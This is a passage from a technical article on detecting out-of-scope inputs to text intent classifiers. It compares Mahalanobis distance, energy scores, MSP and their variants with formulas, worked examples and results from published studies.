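We can calculate the error from setting the threshold on the fitting data under the same Gaussian assumption, if the classes are separated well enough that the nearest class is the correct one. With 1,500 examples in 150 classes, no fitting example can have a distance above 1,350. New ID texts average 2,180 with a standard deviation of about 170, so even a threshold set at the largest fitting score would reject practically every supported request. With the full 15,000 examples, the average distances for fitting examples and new ID texts differ by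 only 58, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the fitting data would still reject more than 40% of new ID texts.

Fine-tuning is likely to widen the gap. The calculation assumes that the encoder was not trained on the fitting examples, but fine-tuning on them has already pulled their embeddings towards their classes. Shrinkage reduces the error from unreliable directions, but it cannot make the fitting examples representative of new ones.

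The threshold therefore has to come from ID texts that were not used to fine-tune the encoder or fit the means and covariance, such as those in CLINC150's validation set. With only five or ten examples per intent, holding some back leaves even fewer for training. One way around this is to split the examples into folds and, for each fold, fine-tune and fit on the other folds, then score the one left out.

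## Computing an energy score and training a model to widen the gap

The energy score is a single number computed from a trained classifier's logits, so it needs no means, covariance or stored embeddings. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for MSP and tested it on images. They also trained classifiers to widen the gap in this score between ID and OOD inputs, which requires examples of outliers.

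### From the softmax denominator to a score

An energy-based model gives every input a number, its energy, and treats inputs with low energy as likely. To read a classifier this way, Liu and colleagues set the energy of a text $x$ paired with a label $c$ to minus the logit, $E(x,c)=-z_c$. With a temperature $T$, which is 1 in an ordinary classifier, the softmax then becomes

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\frac{e^{-E(x,c)/T}}{e^{-E(x)/T}}.$$

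Equating the two denominators gives the energy of the text itself:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=E(x)=-T\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

The largest logit mostly determines the energy. At $T=1$, the negative energy is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log C$, which is 5.0 for the 150 intents of CLINC150. When the classifier is confident, the negative energy is almost equal to the largest logit.

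Raising the temperature spreads the weight over all the logits. For very large $T$, the energy approaches a constant minus the *average* logit, which is a weak indicator of whether any one class fits. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 got worse as they raised $T$ from 1 to 1,000. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reports relatively good results on CLINC150 with temperatures between 0.5 and 1. There is little reason to change $T$ from 1, so the rest of this section uses $T=1$.

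The energy score requires fitting only the classifier and a threshold. Computing it takes one exponential per class and one logarithm, and most numerical libraries have a log-sum-exp function that avoids overflow when logits are large. However, the score needs a trained output layer, while Mahalanobis distance can work directly on the embeddings of a frozen encoder.

### How energy differs from MSP

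Taking the logarithm of the highest softmax probability gives

$$\log\max_c p_c(x)=\max_c z_c-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}=\max_c z_c+E(x).$$

Log MSP is therefore the energy plus the largest logit. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes MSP a worse score than energy. ID inputs tend to have lower energies and higher top logits than OOD inputs, so adding the two terms cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

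Two logit vectors that differ only by a constant show what is lost:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 3 | 0.976 | −8.02 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | −3.02 |

MSP cannot distinguish these inputs, but the energy score ranks the second as more likely OOD. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

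The energy score loses information too. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 give an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −5.01. Logits of 5, 5 and 0 give an MSP of 0.50 and an energy of −5.70, so energy rates the input that fits two classes equally well as more familiar than the one that clearly fits only one. This ranking is sensible if the input is an ambiguous but supported request, but wrong if the input is ambiguous because no label fits. Energy is the better score only if the overall level of the logits predicts familiarity better than the gaps between them do.

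### Whether energy tracks input density

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that energy scores "are provably aligned with the density of inputs". If true, a high energy would mean that the text is rare under the distribution behind the training data. The argument starts from the formula

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad \log p(x)=-E(x)-\log Z,$$

in which $Z$ is the same for every input, so ranking by energy is the same as ranking by density. But almost any function $E$ defines some density in this way. Whether it is the density of the *data* depends on how training shapes $E$.

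Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not fix the level of the energy. For a text with correct label $y$ the loss is

$$\ell=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Adding a constant $k$ to all the logits lowers the first term by $k$ and raises the second by $k$, so the loss and class probabilities stay the same while the energy falls by $k$. The constant can be different for every input. Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) pointed out this extra degree of freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, and *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes it in the same terms. Burapacheep and Li (2024) used it in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* to give a short proof that energy need not reflect density. Li also co-wrote the original energy paper.

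An ordinary output layer can produce such shifts. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of $W$ changes all of a text's logits by $v^\top h$, which varies with the embedding $h$. Suppose two texts have energies of −8 and −3, and $v^\top h$ is −6 for the first and 0 for the second. Their energies become −2 and −3, which reverses their ranking without changing any prediction or the training loss.

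Liu and colleagues do give a reason to expect low energies on ID data. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}=(1-p_y)\frac{\partial E(x,y)}{\partial\theta}-\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\frac{\partial E(x,j)}{\partial\theta}.$$

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energies of the others. The correct label's term usually dominates the sum inside $E(x)$, so the energy of the text should fall overall.

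If a small training step of size $\eta$ acts directly on the logits, the energy changes by about $-\eta\,(p_y-\sum_j p_j^2)$. The sum of squares is never larger than the highest probability, so the energy does not rise when the correct label already has the highest probability. It rises for a text with probability 0.9 on a wrong label and 0.1 on the correct one. The decrease also shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1.

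This argument makes low energies on the training data plausible, but it covers only ID texts. The same weights also process OOD texts, whose energies may fall as well. The argument also gives no reason to expect a rare ID text to end up with a higher energy than a common one, as it would if energy tracked density.

In practice, the freedom to shift the logits is less of a problem than it could be. The gradients for the rows of $W$ always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average row. Output layers usually start with small random weights, which keeps the average logit near zero, so a text can have a high top logit only if its other logits are low. Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT-type classifiers, rescales each weight's step separately, so the average can drift. The level of the energy therefore depends on the initialisation and optimiser, which differ between models,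 rather than on the loss.

Image experiments suggest that the energy score's advantage over MSP depends on the model's architecture and training. Burapacheep and Li compared detectors for ImageNet classifiers on three far-OOD datasets, using FPR95 (lower is better). With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the average was 38% for energy and 51% for MSP. With ViT-B-16, a transformer, it was 85% for energy and 52% for MSP. An advantage on one model is therefore weak evidence of an advantage on another.

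Burapacheep and Li also show how to restore the link between energy and density. They scale every embedding and class vector to length one and assume that each class's embeddings cluster around its vector in a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-like shape on the sphere, with equal tightness for all classes. If the classes are also equally common, the negative energy equals the log density of the embedding up to scaling and a constant. Their version reached an average FPR95 of 15% with ResNet-50 and 39% with ViT-B-16. It requires training the network in this form, so it can't be applied to an existing classifier.

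A closer fit to the density does not guarantee a better detector. Grathwohl and colleagues trained the energy to model the density of images by lowering it on real images and raising it on images sampled from the model. The resulting density distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 67%, while Liu and colleagues got 91% with the energy of an ordinary classifier. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) defines the same energy for a text encoder, as part of a method for making its probabilities more accurate. The density interpretation is a reason to try an untrained energy score, but the decision to use one has to rest on test results.

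### Energy-bounded training

Liu and colleagues' second proposal is to teach the classifier the gap directly. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, with weight $\lambda$, and compute it on ID examples and on a separate set of unlabelled outliers:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

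Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows with the square of the distance from it on the other. The loss penalizes ID examples when their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers when theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$. With the margins that worked best on CIFAR-10, −23 and −5, the penalty is 64 for an ID image at −15 and 9 for an outlier at −8. It is zero for an ID image at −25 or an outlier at −2. Because the margins are fixed energy values, the penalty changes when all the logits shift by the same amount. At least for inputs like those used in training, it therefore fixes the overall logit level, which cross-entropy leaves undetermined.

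The margin for ID data, $m_{\text{in}}$, must be lower than the margin for outliers, $m_{\text{out}}$. The main text of the paper swaps the candidate values, giving −3 to −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$, while its appendix gives the correct order. Using the swapped values would disable the method. With $m_{\text{in}}=-5$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-23$, for example, an ID input and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without any penalty. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui, 2021) applies the same loss to classifiers of source code, with unlabelled code from public repositories as outliers, and repeats the swapped ranges.

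For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues drew outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing images that appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned for ten epochs with $\lambda=0.1$. Average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 51.0% for MSP, 33.0% for energy without fine-tuning and 3.3% with it. Classification error hardly changed, going from 5.2% to 4.9%.

These figures made the method well known, but without retraining, average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and MSP had the higher AUROC on two of the six datasets. Most of the gain from retraining came from using outliers, rather than from the energy loss itself. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the softmax to give every class the same probability on outliers, reached a false-positive rate of 8.5% with the same images. The energy loss accounts for the remaining 5.2 points. False-positive rates were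 higher on the harder CIFAR-100, at 80.4% for MSP, 73.6% for energy and 47.6% after energy training.

### Outliers made by changing words

A web-scale image collection has no obvious counterpart for a banking assistant. Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, therefore made outliers out of the training queries themselves. Their method, GOT, has three steps:

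1. Find the words that carry the intent. A language model trained on the known intents estimates how likely each word is given its intent, and GPT-2, a general language model, estimates how likely it is without that information. Words with a large total difference over the intent's queries count as intent words.
2. Replace one such word. BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, and the method prefers those that the known intents rarely use in that position. In "How much did I spend this week", "spend" becomes "drink" or "lose".
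3. Weight the results. The method estimates how much each new query hurts the classifier's loss on ID validation data, and gives harmful ones less weight.

The third step is needed because some replacements preserve the meaning. Changing "benefits" to "services" in a question about insurance left a query the assistant could still answer, and the method gave it a weight of only 0.19. None of the steps uses real OOD queries.

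Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150, with 100 generated queries per intent, and on SNIPS, with 1,800 per intent. They used margins of −8 and −5, which are much closer together than those used for images, so margins do not transfer between models. On SNIPS they held out both of the easily confused search intents (creative works and film screenings), avoiding the hardest kind of split. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The paper does not state which class is positive for FPR95.

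| Score | Training outliers | CLINC150: AUROC / FPR95 / AUPR | SNIPS: AUROC / FPR95 / AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 95.5 / 16.4 / 81.4 | 95.1 / 37.0 / 92.2 |
| Mahalanobis | none | 96.9 / 11.8 / 87.1 | 97.9 / 8.8 / 96.4 |
| Energy | none | 96.7 / 14.3 / 89.7 | 94.4 / 49.7 / 92.4 |
| Energy | Wikipedia sentences | 96.1 / 17.0 / 88.9 | not tested |
| Energy | changed words, unweighted | 97.2 / 12.3 / 90.9 | 97.9 / 8.3 / 96.9 |
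| Energy | changed words, weighted | 97.3 / 11.4 / 91.4 | 98.9 / 3.9 / 97.2 |
| MSP | changed words, weighted | 97.2 / 11.8 / 90.3 | not tested |

Without training, energy beat MSP on CLINC150 but had a clearly worse FPR95 on SNIPS. Training with changed words helped on both datasets, but much more on SNIPS, where FPR95 fell from 50% to 4%. On CLINC150, AUROC rose 0.6 points, which left the trained energy score only slightly ahead of a Mahalanobis detector trained without outliers.

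The source of the outliers mattered more than the choice between energy and MSP. Training with the 14,750 Wikipedia sentences made the detector slightly worse than training with no outliers, even with the best of several settings. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to how little the sentences resemble the known queries. A classifier can easily tell an encyclopedia sentence from a request by its style, so it can satisfy the energy penalty without learning anything about unsupported requests. Good outliers improved MSP until it performed almost as well as the trained energy score.

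*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found a similar dependence in images. A CIFAR-10 network trained by outlier exposure got better at detecting most OOD datasets with new classes, but not handwritten digits, which differ a lot from natural photographs. It also generalised worse than a normally trained network to images of known classes whose appearance had changed. The text equivalent would be a classifier that becomes less accurate on supported requests written in an unfamiliar style, which ordinary ID test data would not reveal.

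### Real outliers and outliers written by language models

A small number of genuine OOD queries can also serve for energy training. Wu and colleagues used the 100 out-of-scope queries that CLINC150 provides for training, with a recurrent network as the classifier. They replaced the two margins with one:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;m+E(x_{\text{ID}})-E(x_{\text{outlier}}))\big]$$

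This loss requires only that an outlier's energy exceed an ID query's by $m$, and $m = 19$ worked best in the experiments. F1 on the out-of-scope queries was 44.9% for MSP, 69.6% for energy without outliers and 74.1% with the margin loss. With half the training data per intent, the loss raised the energy score's F1 from 66.5% to 73.0%. The large gap between MSP and energy should be read with some caution, because F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. The gain from training is probably somewhat overstated too, since the training outliers and the test queries come from the same collection effort.

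Wu and colleagues describe a single margin as easier to tune and less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues had tried one and preferred two, because a single margin kept the difference between energies stable but not the energies themselves. This happens because adding the same amount to every energy leaves the single-margin loss unchanged. When Wu and colleagues tested both losses with MSP, with a local density score and with Mahalanobis distance, the single-margin loss scored 2 to 5 F1 points higher. But they did not report results for the two-margin loss with the energy score, the combination it was designed for. With either loss, a team should reset the threshold after each retraining, and with a single margin the old threshold may be far off.

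Large language models now offer a cheaper way to get outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write them. For near-OOD data, the prompt contained examples from the ID data. For far-OOD data, the model first wrote a few seed examples of the other domain to guide the rest. A filter removed texts that were invalid, repetitive or the wrong length. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 13B with an additional "OOD" class instead of using an energy loss. One of their baselines was the energy score of a plain two-class model. The ID tasks were to detect toxic comments (Civil Comments) and harmful chatbot answers (BeaverTails). The table gives FPR95 in percent.

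| Known task | OOD texts | Energy, no outliers | Extra class, synthetic outliers | Extra class, real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | programming problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | film reviews | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen) | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails | maths problems | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
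| BeaverTails | programming problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | two other harm categories | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| BeaverTails | two further harm categories | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

The energy score misclassified almost every maths problem as a comment to check for toxicity, although a person would immediately spot these far-OOD texts. Its good result on intents therefore does not generalise to a two-class task with a different model. Training with synthetic outliers eliminated the far-OOD errors but helped much less on the near-OOD harm categories, where even real outliers left many errors.

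The comparison favours the synthetic outliers in one respect, because Abbas and colleagues generated them to match each OOD dataset. The detector for maths problems, for example, had trained on synthetic maths problems, whereas a deployed system receives inputs that nobody has anticipated. A model trained on synthetic hate speech and maths also rejected all the programming problems, so there was some transfer, but programming problems are fairly close to maths.

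Training the extra class also reduced accuracy on the known task in some cases, most of all on BeaverTails with the first pair of harm categories, where it fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. A separate detector avoids this. On Civil Comments with film reviews, Abbas and colleagues kept the original classifier for its predictions and fine-tuned a second model to recognise OOD texts. Accuracy stayed at 92.0% and FPR95 was 8.1%, slightly better than with the combined model. The extra class had failed for Wu and colleagues, who trained it on 100 real outliers and got an F1 of 31%. Abbas and colleagues usually had about as many outliers as examples of each known class, which probably explains much of the difference.

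More recent work combines generated outliers with losses similar to Liu and colleagues' original. *Both Topology and Text Matter* (2026) detects OOD nodes in graphs whose nodes carry text. It uses a language model to identify likely outliers, then applies a squared penalty with two margins to whatever score the detector uses. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) builds on a method that needs no outlier inputs. That method fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, samples artificial embeddings from the tails, and trains the network to distinguish their energies from those of real embeddings. In principle, this would also work with text embeddings. But finding the tails of a Gaussian in 768 dimensions requires a reliable covariance estimate, so a team with only a few examples per intent would face the same estimation problem as with Mahalanobis distance.

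## What each score can and cannot detect

If each class's embeddings are Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the energy score is the negative log density of the embedding with one term missing. Mahalanobis distance keeps that term, which accounts for most of the differences in what the two scores detect.

### The term that energy leaves out

Let the classes have means $\mu_c$, shared covariance $\Sigma$ and prior probabilities $\pi_c$, and write $D_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$ for the squared distance to class $c$. The density of an embedding is then

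$$p(h)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d|\Sigma|}}\sum_c \pi_c\,e^{-D_c(h)/2}.$$

Multiplying out the distance gives

$$-\tfrac12 D_c(h)+\log\pi_c=-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+z_c,\qquad z_c=\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c.$$

The $z_c$ are the logits that Lee and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule for such classes. Call the linear layer that produces them the matching layer. The quadratic term cancels in the softmax, but in the density it only moves outside the sum:

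$$\log p(h)=-E(h)-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}$$

The quadratic term is thus one of the shifts that change a text's energy but not its class probabilities. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) makes this point by comparing the logits $z_c$ with $-\tfrac12D_c$. With equal priors, only the energy computed from $-\tfrac12D_c$ follows the density. No linear layer can produce these logits, because they are quadratic in $h$.

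Morteza and Li propose the OOD score $-\log\sum_c e^{-D_c/2}$, which is the energy of the logits $-D_c/2$, where $D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. They argue that it matches the density better than Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the nearest class. In practice the two scores are nearly the same, because theirs is at most half the smallest squared distance and at least that value minus $\log C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 150 classes $\log C$ is 5.0, while half the average squared distance is about 384 or more for RoBERTa-base. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the average FPR95 was 57.0% for both scores and 73.6% for energy. On CIFAR-10 it was 37.2% for their score, 37.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 33.0% for energy, although energy also had the lowest AUROC. Keeping the quadratic term changes the results much more than summing over the classes does,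 but it does not improve every measure.

### Four embeddings

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the missing term. Two equally common classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). They share a covariance in which the coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The matching layer's logits are $2h_1-2$ and $-2h_1-2$, omitting the log prior, which is the same for both classes.

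The table gives the scores of four embeddings. The last row is the threshold that accepts 95% of embeddings from the two classes, and scores above it are in bold.

| Embedding | Mahalanobis | Energy | One minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a class mean | 0 | −2.0 | 0.0003 |
| (2, 1), off to the side | **25** | −2.0 | 0.0003 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 4 | **1.3** | **0.5** |
| (6, 0), far beyond a class mean | **16** | −10.0 | less than 0.0001 |
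| Threshold | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The embedding at (2, 1) is five standard deviations from the class mean in the second coordinate. Both classes have the same mean in that coordinate, so it doesn't help tell them apart and has no weight in the logits, and so energy and MSP are the same as at the class mean. A text like this would contain the usual cues for a known intent, along with something unusual that the classifier doesn't use to distinguish intents.

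At (6, 0), the energy score is misleading because it rates the embedding as more familiar than the class mean. Moving outwards along a class direction keeps raising the top logit. Including the quadratic term would more than cancel this increase. Leaving out the constant, the log density is 10 − 18 = −8 at (6, 0), compared with 2 − 2 = 0 at the class mean.

Mahalanobis distance misses the midpoint, which is only two standard deviations from each class. A density threshold that rejected the midpoint would also reject about a quarter of embeddings from the two classes, because their density is even lower. Energy and MSP reject the midpoint because neither class fits it well. If unsupported requests tend to fall between known intents, energy and MSP are better at detecting them.

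In this symmetric two-class case, energy and MSP both depend only on the absolute value of the first coordinate, so they rank embeddings in the same order. With more classes or asymmetric ones, their rankings can differ.

Mahalanobis distance and energy fail on different embeddings, so a team can use both. If each threshold is set to accept 97.5% of ID inputs, a detector that rejects any input rejected by either score catches all three unusual embeddings and rejects at most 5% of ID inputs. But no combination of these scores can catch an unsupported text whose embedding is at (2, 0), because every score is computed from the embedding. Only a different encoder can separate that text from the supported ones.

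### Directions that the logits ignore

The second coordinate in the example belongs to the *null space* of the output layer, the set of directions $v$ with $Wv=0$. Moving an embedding any distance in such a direction leaves the logits, and therefore the energy, unchanged. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a blind spot of the energy score and notes that it exists whenever the embedding has more dimensions than there are classes.

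Nearly every text classifier has more embedding dimensions ($d$) than classes ($C$), so energy and MSP miss any movement in the null space of its last linear layer. This null space has at least $d-C$ dimensions, which is 618 of RoBERTa-base's 768 for CLINC150 and 756 for ROSTD's 12 intents. For RoBERTa's standard classification head, these counts apply to the vector just before the last linear layer. MSP ignores one more direction if some movement raises all the logits equally. The toxicity classifier on which Abbas and colleagues tested energy had thousands of embedding dimensions but only two logits, which may partly explain why energy accepted almost all the maths problems.

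A large null space hurts detection only if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in those directions. Image experiments suggest they often do. *ViM* (2022) tested a score based on the angle between an embedding and the null space. With photographs of textures as OOD inputs, this score had an AUROC of 95.5%, higher than the logit-based scores.

*Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) measures the variation that energy cannot detect with $\operatorname{tr}(P\hat\Sigma_cP)$, where $P$ is the projection onto the null space and $\hat\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of class $c$. This is the part of the within-class variance that leaves the logits unchanged. In the example, it is 0.04 out of a total of 1.04. A low value does not show that energy will detect OOD inputs, because it describes only ID inputs. The variance in the example is small because ID embeddings stay close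 to zero in the null-space coordinate, so a value of 1 there strongly suggests that an input is OOD.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose two remedies that require training. One adds a linear layer that shrinks the embedding before the output layer, and the other penalises output layers in which some direction outside the null space has very little effect on the logits. Their methods cut average FPR95 from 40% to 36% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when applied to a detector trained with synthetic outlier images. The added layer cannot remove the blind spot from the encoder's own embedding, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single layer that still has at most $C$ outputs. Any improvement must therefore come from how training changes the embedding.

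### Variants that keep or drop directions

Several variants of Mahalanobis distance change how much weight such directions get. Two of them come from Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*. The *partial* distance uses only some principal directions of the covariance. With eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ in descending order, eigenvectors $v_j$ and a chosen set $S$ of directions, it is

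$$D_{c,S}(h)=\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\left(v_j^\top(h-\hat\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Including every direction gives the ordinary distance. The *marginal* distance ignores the class labels altogether. It fits one Gaussian to all the training embeddings, with mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$, and measures the distance from that:

$$D_0(h)=(h-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_0)$$

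Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, instead subtract the marginal distance from the ordinary one. The result is the *relative* Mahalanobis distance:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c D_c(h)-D_0(h)$$

Up to constants, the relative Mahalanobis distance is twice the log of the ratio of the embedding's likelihood under the Gaussian for all the data to its likelihood under the Gaussian for the nearest class. If the density of OOD inputs were known, the best possible detector would compare it with the ID density. Thresholding the ID density alone would be optimal only if OOD inputs were spread evenly over the space. Relative distance uses the Gaussian for all the data in place of the unknown OOD density.

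In the example, the single Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.04, because the gap between the class means adds 4 to the first variance. The variants give these scores, again with bold for scores above the 95% threshold:

| Embedding | Relative | Marginal | Partial, first coordinate | Partial, second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | −0.8 | **25.8** | 0 | **25** |
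| (0, 0) | **4** | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| (6, 0) | **8.8** | **7.2** | **16** | 0 |
| Threshold | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The midpoint scores 4 on both the full distance and the partial distance for the first coordinate, but only the partial distance puts it above the threshold. Ordinary variation in the second coordinate raises the full distance of ID embeddings, and with it the threshold. Relative distance catches the midpoint for the same reason, but it misses (2, 1), where the two distances share the same term of 25. Marginal distance ranks the midpoint as the most typical embedding.

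### What relative distance removes

The cancellation at (2, 1) reflects a general property of relative distance. The covariance of all the embeddings, $\hat\Sigma_0$, is always the within-class covariance $\hat\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means $B$. Because the means of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ directions around their overall mean, $B$ has rank at most $C-1$. The standard formula for inverting such a sum shows that $\hat\Sigma^{-1}-\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}$ has the same rank as $B$, and that relative distance depends on an embedding $h$ only through the differences $(\hat\mu_c-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}h$. For CLINC150, relative distance therefore uses at most 149 of the 768 dimensions.

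The softmax of the matching layer also depends only on these differences, when the layer is computed from the fitted means and covariance. Relative distance therefore fails to detect the same movements as that layer's MSP, whether or not the embeddings are Gaussian. It keeps a quadratic term in the remaining directions, which lets it detect (6, 0). A trained output layer can differ from the matching one, so its MSP may not miss exactly the same movements.

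Ren and colleagues show the advantage of relative distance with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes and two OOD groups differ only in the first dimension, where the OOD means are eight standard deviations from the nearest ID mean. Despite this separation, ordinary distance reached an AUROC of only 83%. The shift raises the average squared distance of OOD points by 64, but the other 1,023 dimensions add random variation with a standard deviation of about 45 to every point's squared distance. Relative distance removes that variation, and it separated the ID and OOD points perfectly. Ordinary distance would do better than relative distance if the OOD points differed only in one of the dimensions where the class means are the same.

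On CLINC150, the relative distance outperformed the ordinary one only before fine-tuning. With a frozen BERT, Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 75.5% for the ordinary distance and 92.0% for the relative one. After three epochs of fine-tuning on the known intents, the ordinary distance reached 97.9%, the relative distance 97.6%, and MSP 97.0%. A frozen encoder represents much information unrelated to the intents, which on this dataset was mostly noise for the detector. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of it, leaving little for the subtraction to correct.

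*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports the same pattern for image encoders, where relative distance helped most for pretrained models not fine-tuned on the known classes. The agreement between text and images makes the CLINC150 result more credible, though that result still comes from one dataset and one encoder.

Fine-tuning does not always make the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reliable. For a BERT-style model of DNA sequences, Ren and colleagues found that its AUROC peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning, when the classifier was still poor, and ended at 55.9%. The relative Mahalanobis distance ended at 72.0%, about the same as maximum softmax probability (MSP). Choosing a checkpoint by classification accuracy would have led to poor detection with the ordinary distance.

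### Where the signal lies

Kamoi and Kobayashi reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the directions that relative distance removes. They used 512-dimensional embeddings from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A classifier using only the nine principal directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

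But the distance in those 503 directions was enough to detect house numbers. The marginal distance reached an AUROC of 93.9% with or without the top nine directions. For the ordinary class-based distance, the top nine alone gave 88.1% and the other 503 gave 94.1%. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that Mahalanobis distance works well mainly because of information that is not important for classification. This undermines the usual justification for using the distance, which is that it measures how well an input fits a class.

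The difference in OOD inputs explains most of the conflict with Ren and colleagues. House numbers are far-OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, and they differ from its training images in many features that it did not need for classification. Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data for a CIFAR-100 classifier. These two datasets contain similar photographs of different things, so they share most of the features that the classifier does not use. On this pair, the 76 directions with the most variance gave an AUROC of 79.7%, all directions gave about 75%, and leaving out the top ones made the result worse. Marginal distance gave 52.9%, which is close to chance.

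By analogy, a maths problem sent to a banking assistant should stand out in directions unrelated to the intents, while an unsupported banking request should not. CLINC150 fits this analogy imperfectly. Its out-of-scope queries resemble the supported ones in style, yet Podolskiy and colleagues found that, in a fine-tuned RoBERTa, they differed from ID queries mainly in the low-variance directions. A team that expects both kinds of OOD input has reason to keep the ordinary distance alongside any variant that drops directions.

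*ReMaD* discards the low-variance directions, which Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful. It keeps enough directions to explain 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, depending on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. With frozen image encoders, it beat both the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the far-OOD test on ImageNet, it raised one encoder's AUROC from 77% to 82%. Low-variance directions may be mostly noise in a frozen encoder but informative in a trained classifier. In the two-dimensional example, *ReMaD* would keep only the first coordinate, so it would miss (2, 1).

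If the distance and the softmax use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with ODIN, which improves on MSP by adjusting the temperature and slightly changing the input. They fitted the combination's weights on images of house numbers and tested it on other OOD images. For one CIFAR-10 network, AUROC was 83% for ODIN, 89% for marginal distance and 96% for both together. But for a CIFAR-100 network, adding ODIN lowered AUROC from 85% to 70%. Weights learned from one kind of OOD input can fail on another, which is a reason to prefer a combination that needs no OOD examples.

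### The length of the embedding

A shared covariance also assumes that every class spreads out in the same way. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider this implausible for softmax classifiers. These classifiers score each class by the inner product of the embedding and that class's weights, so the classes tend to stretch outwards from the origin in different directions, with embedding length varying within each class.

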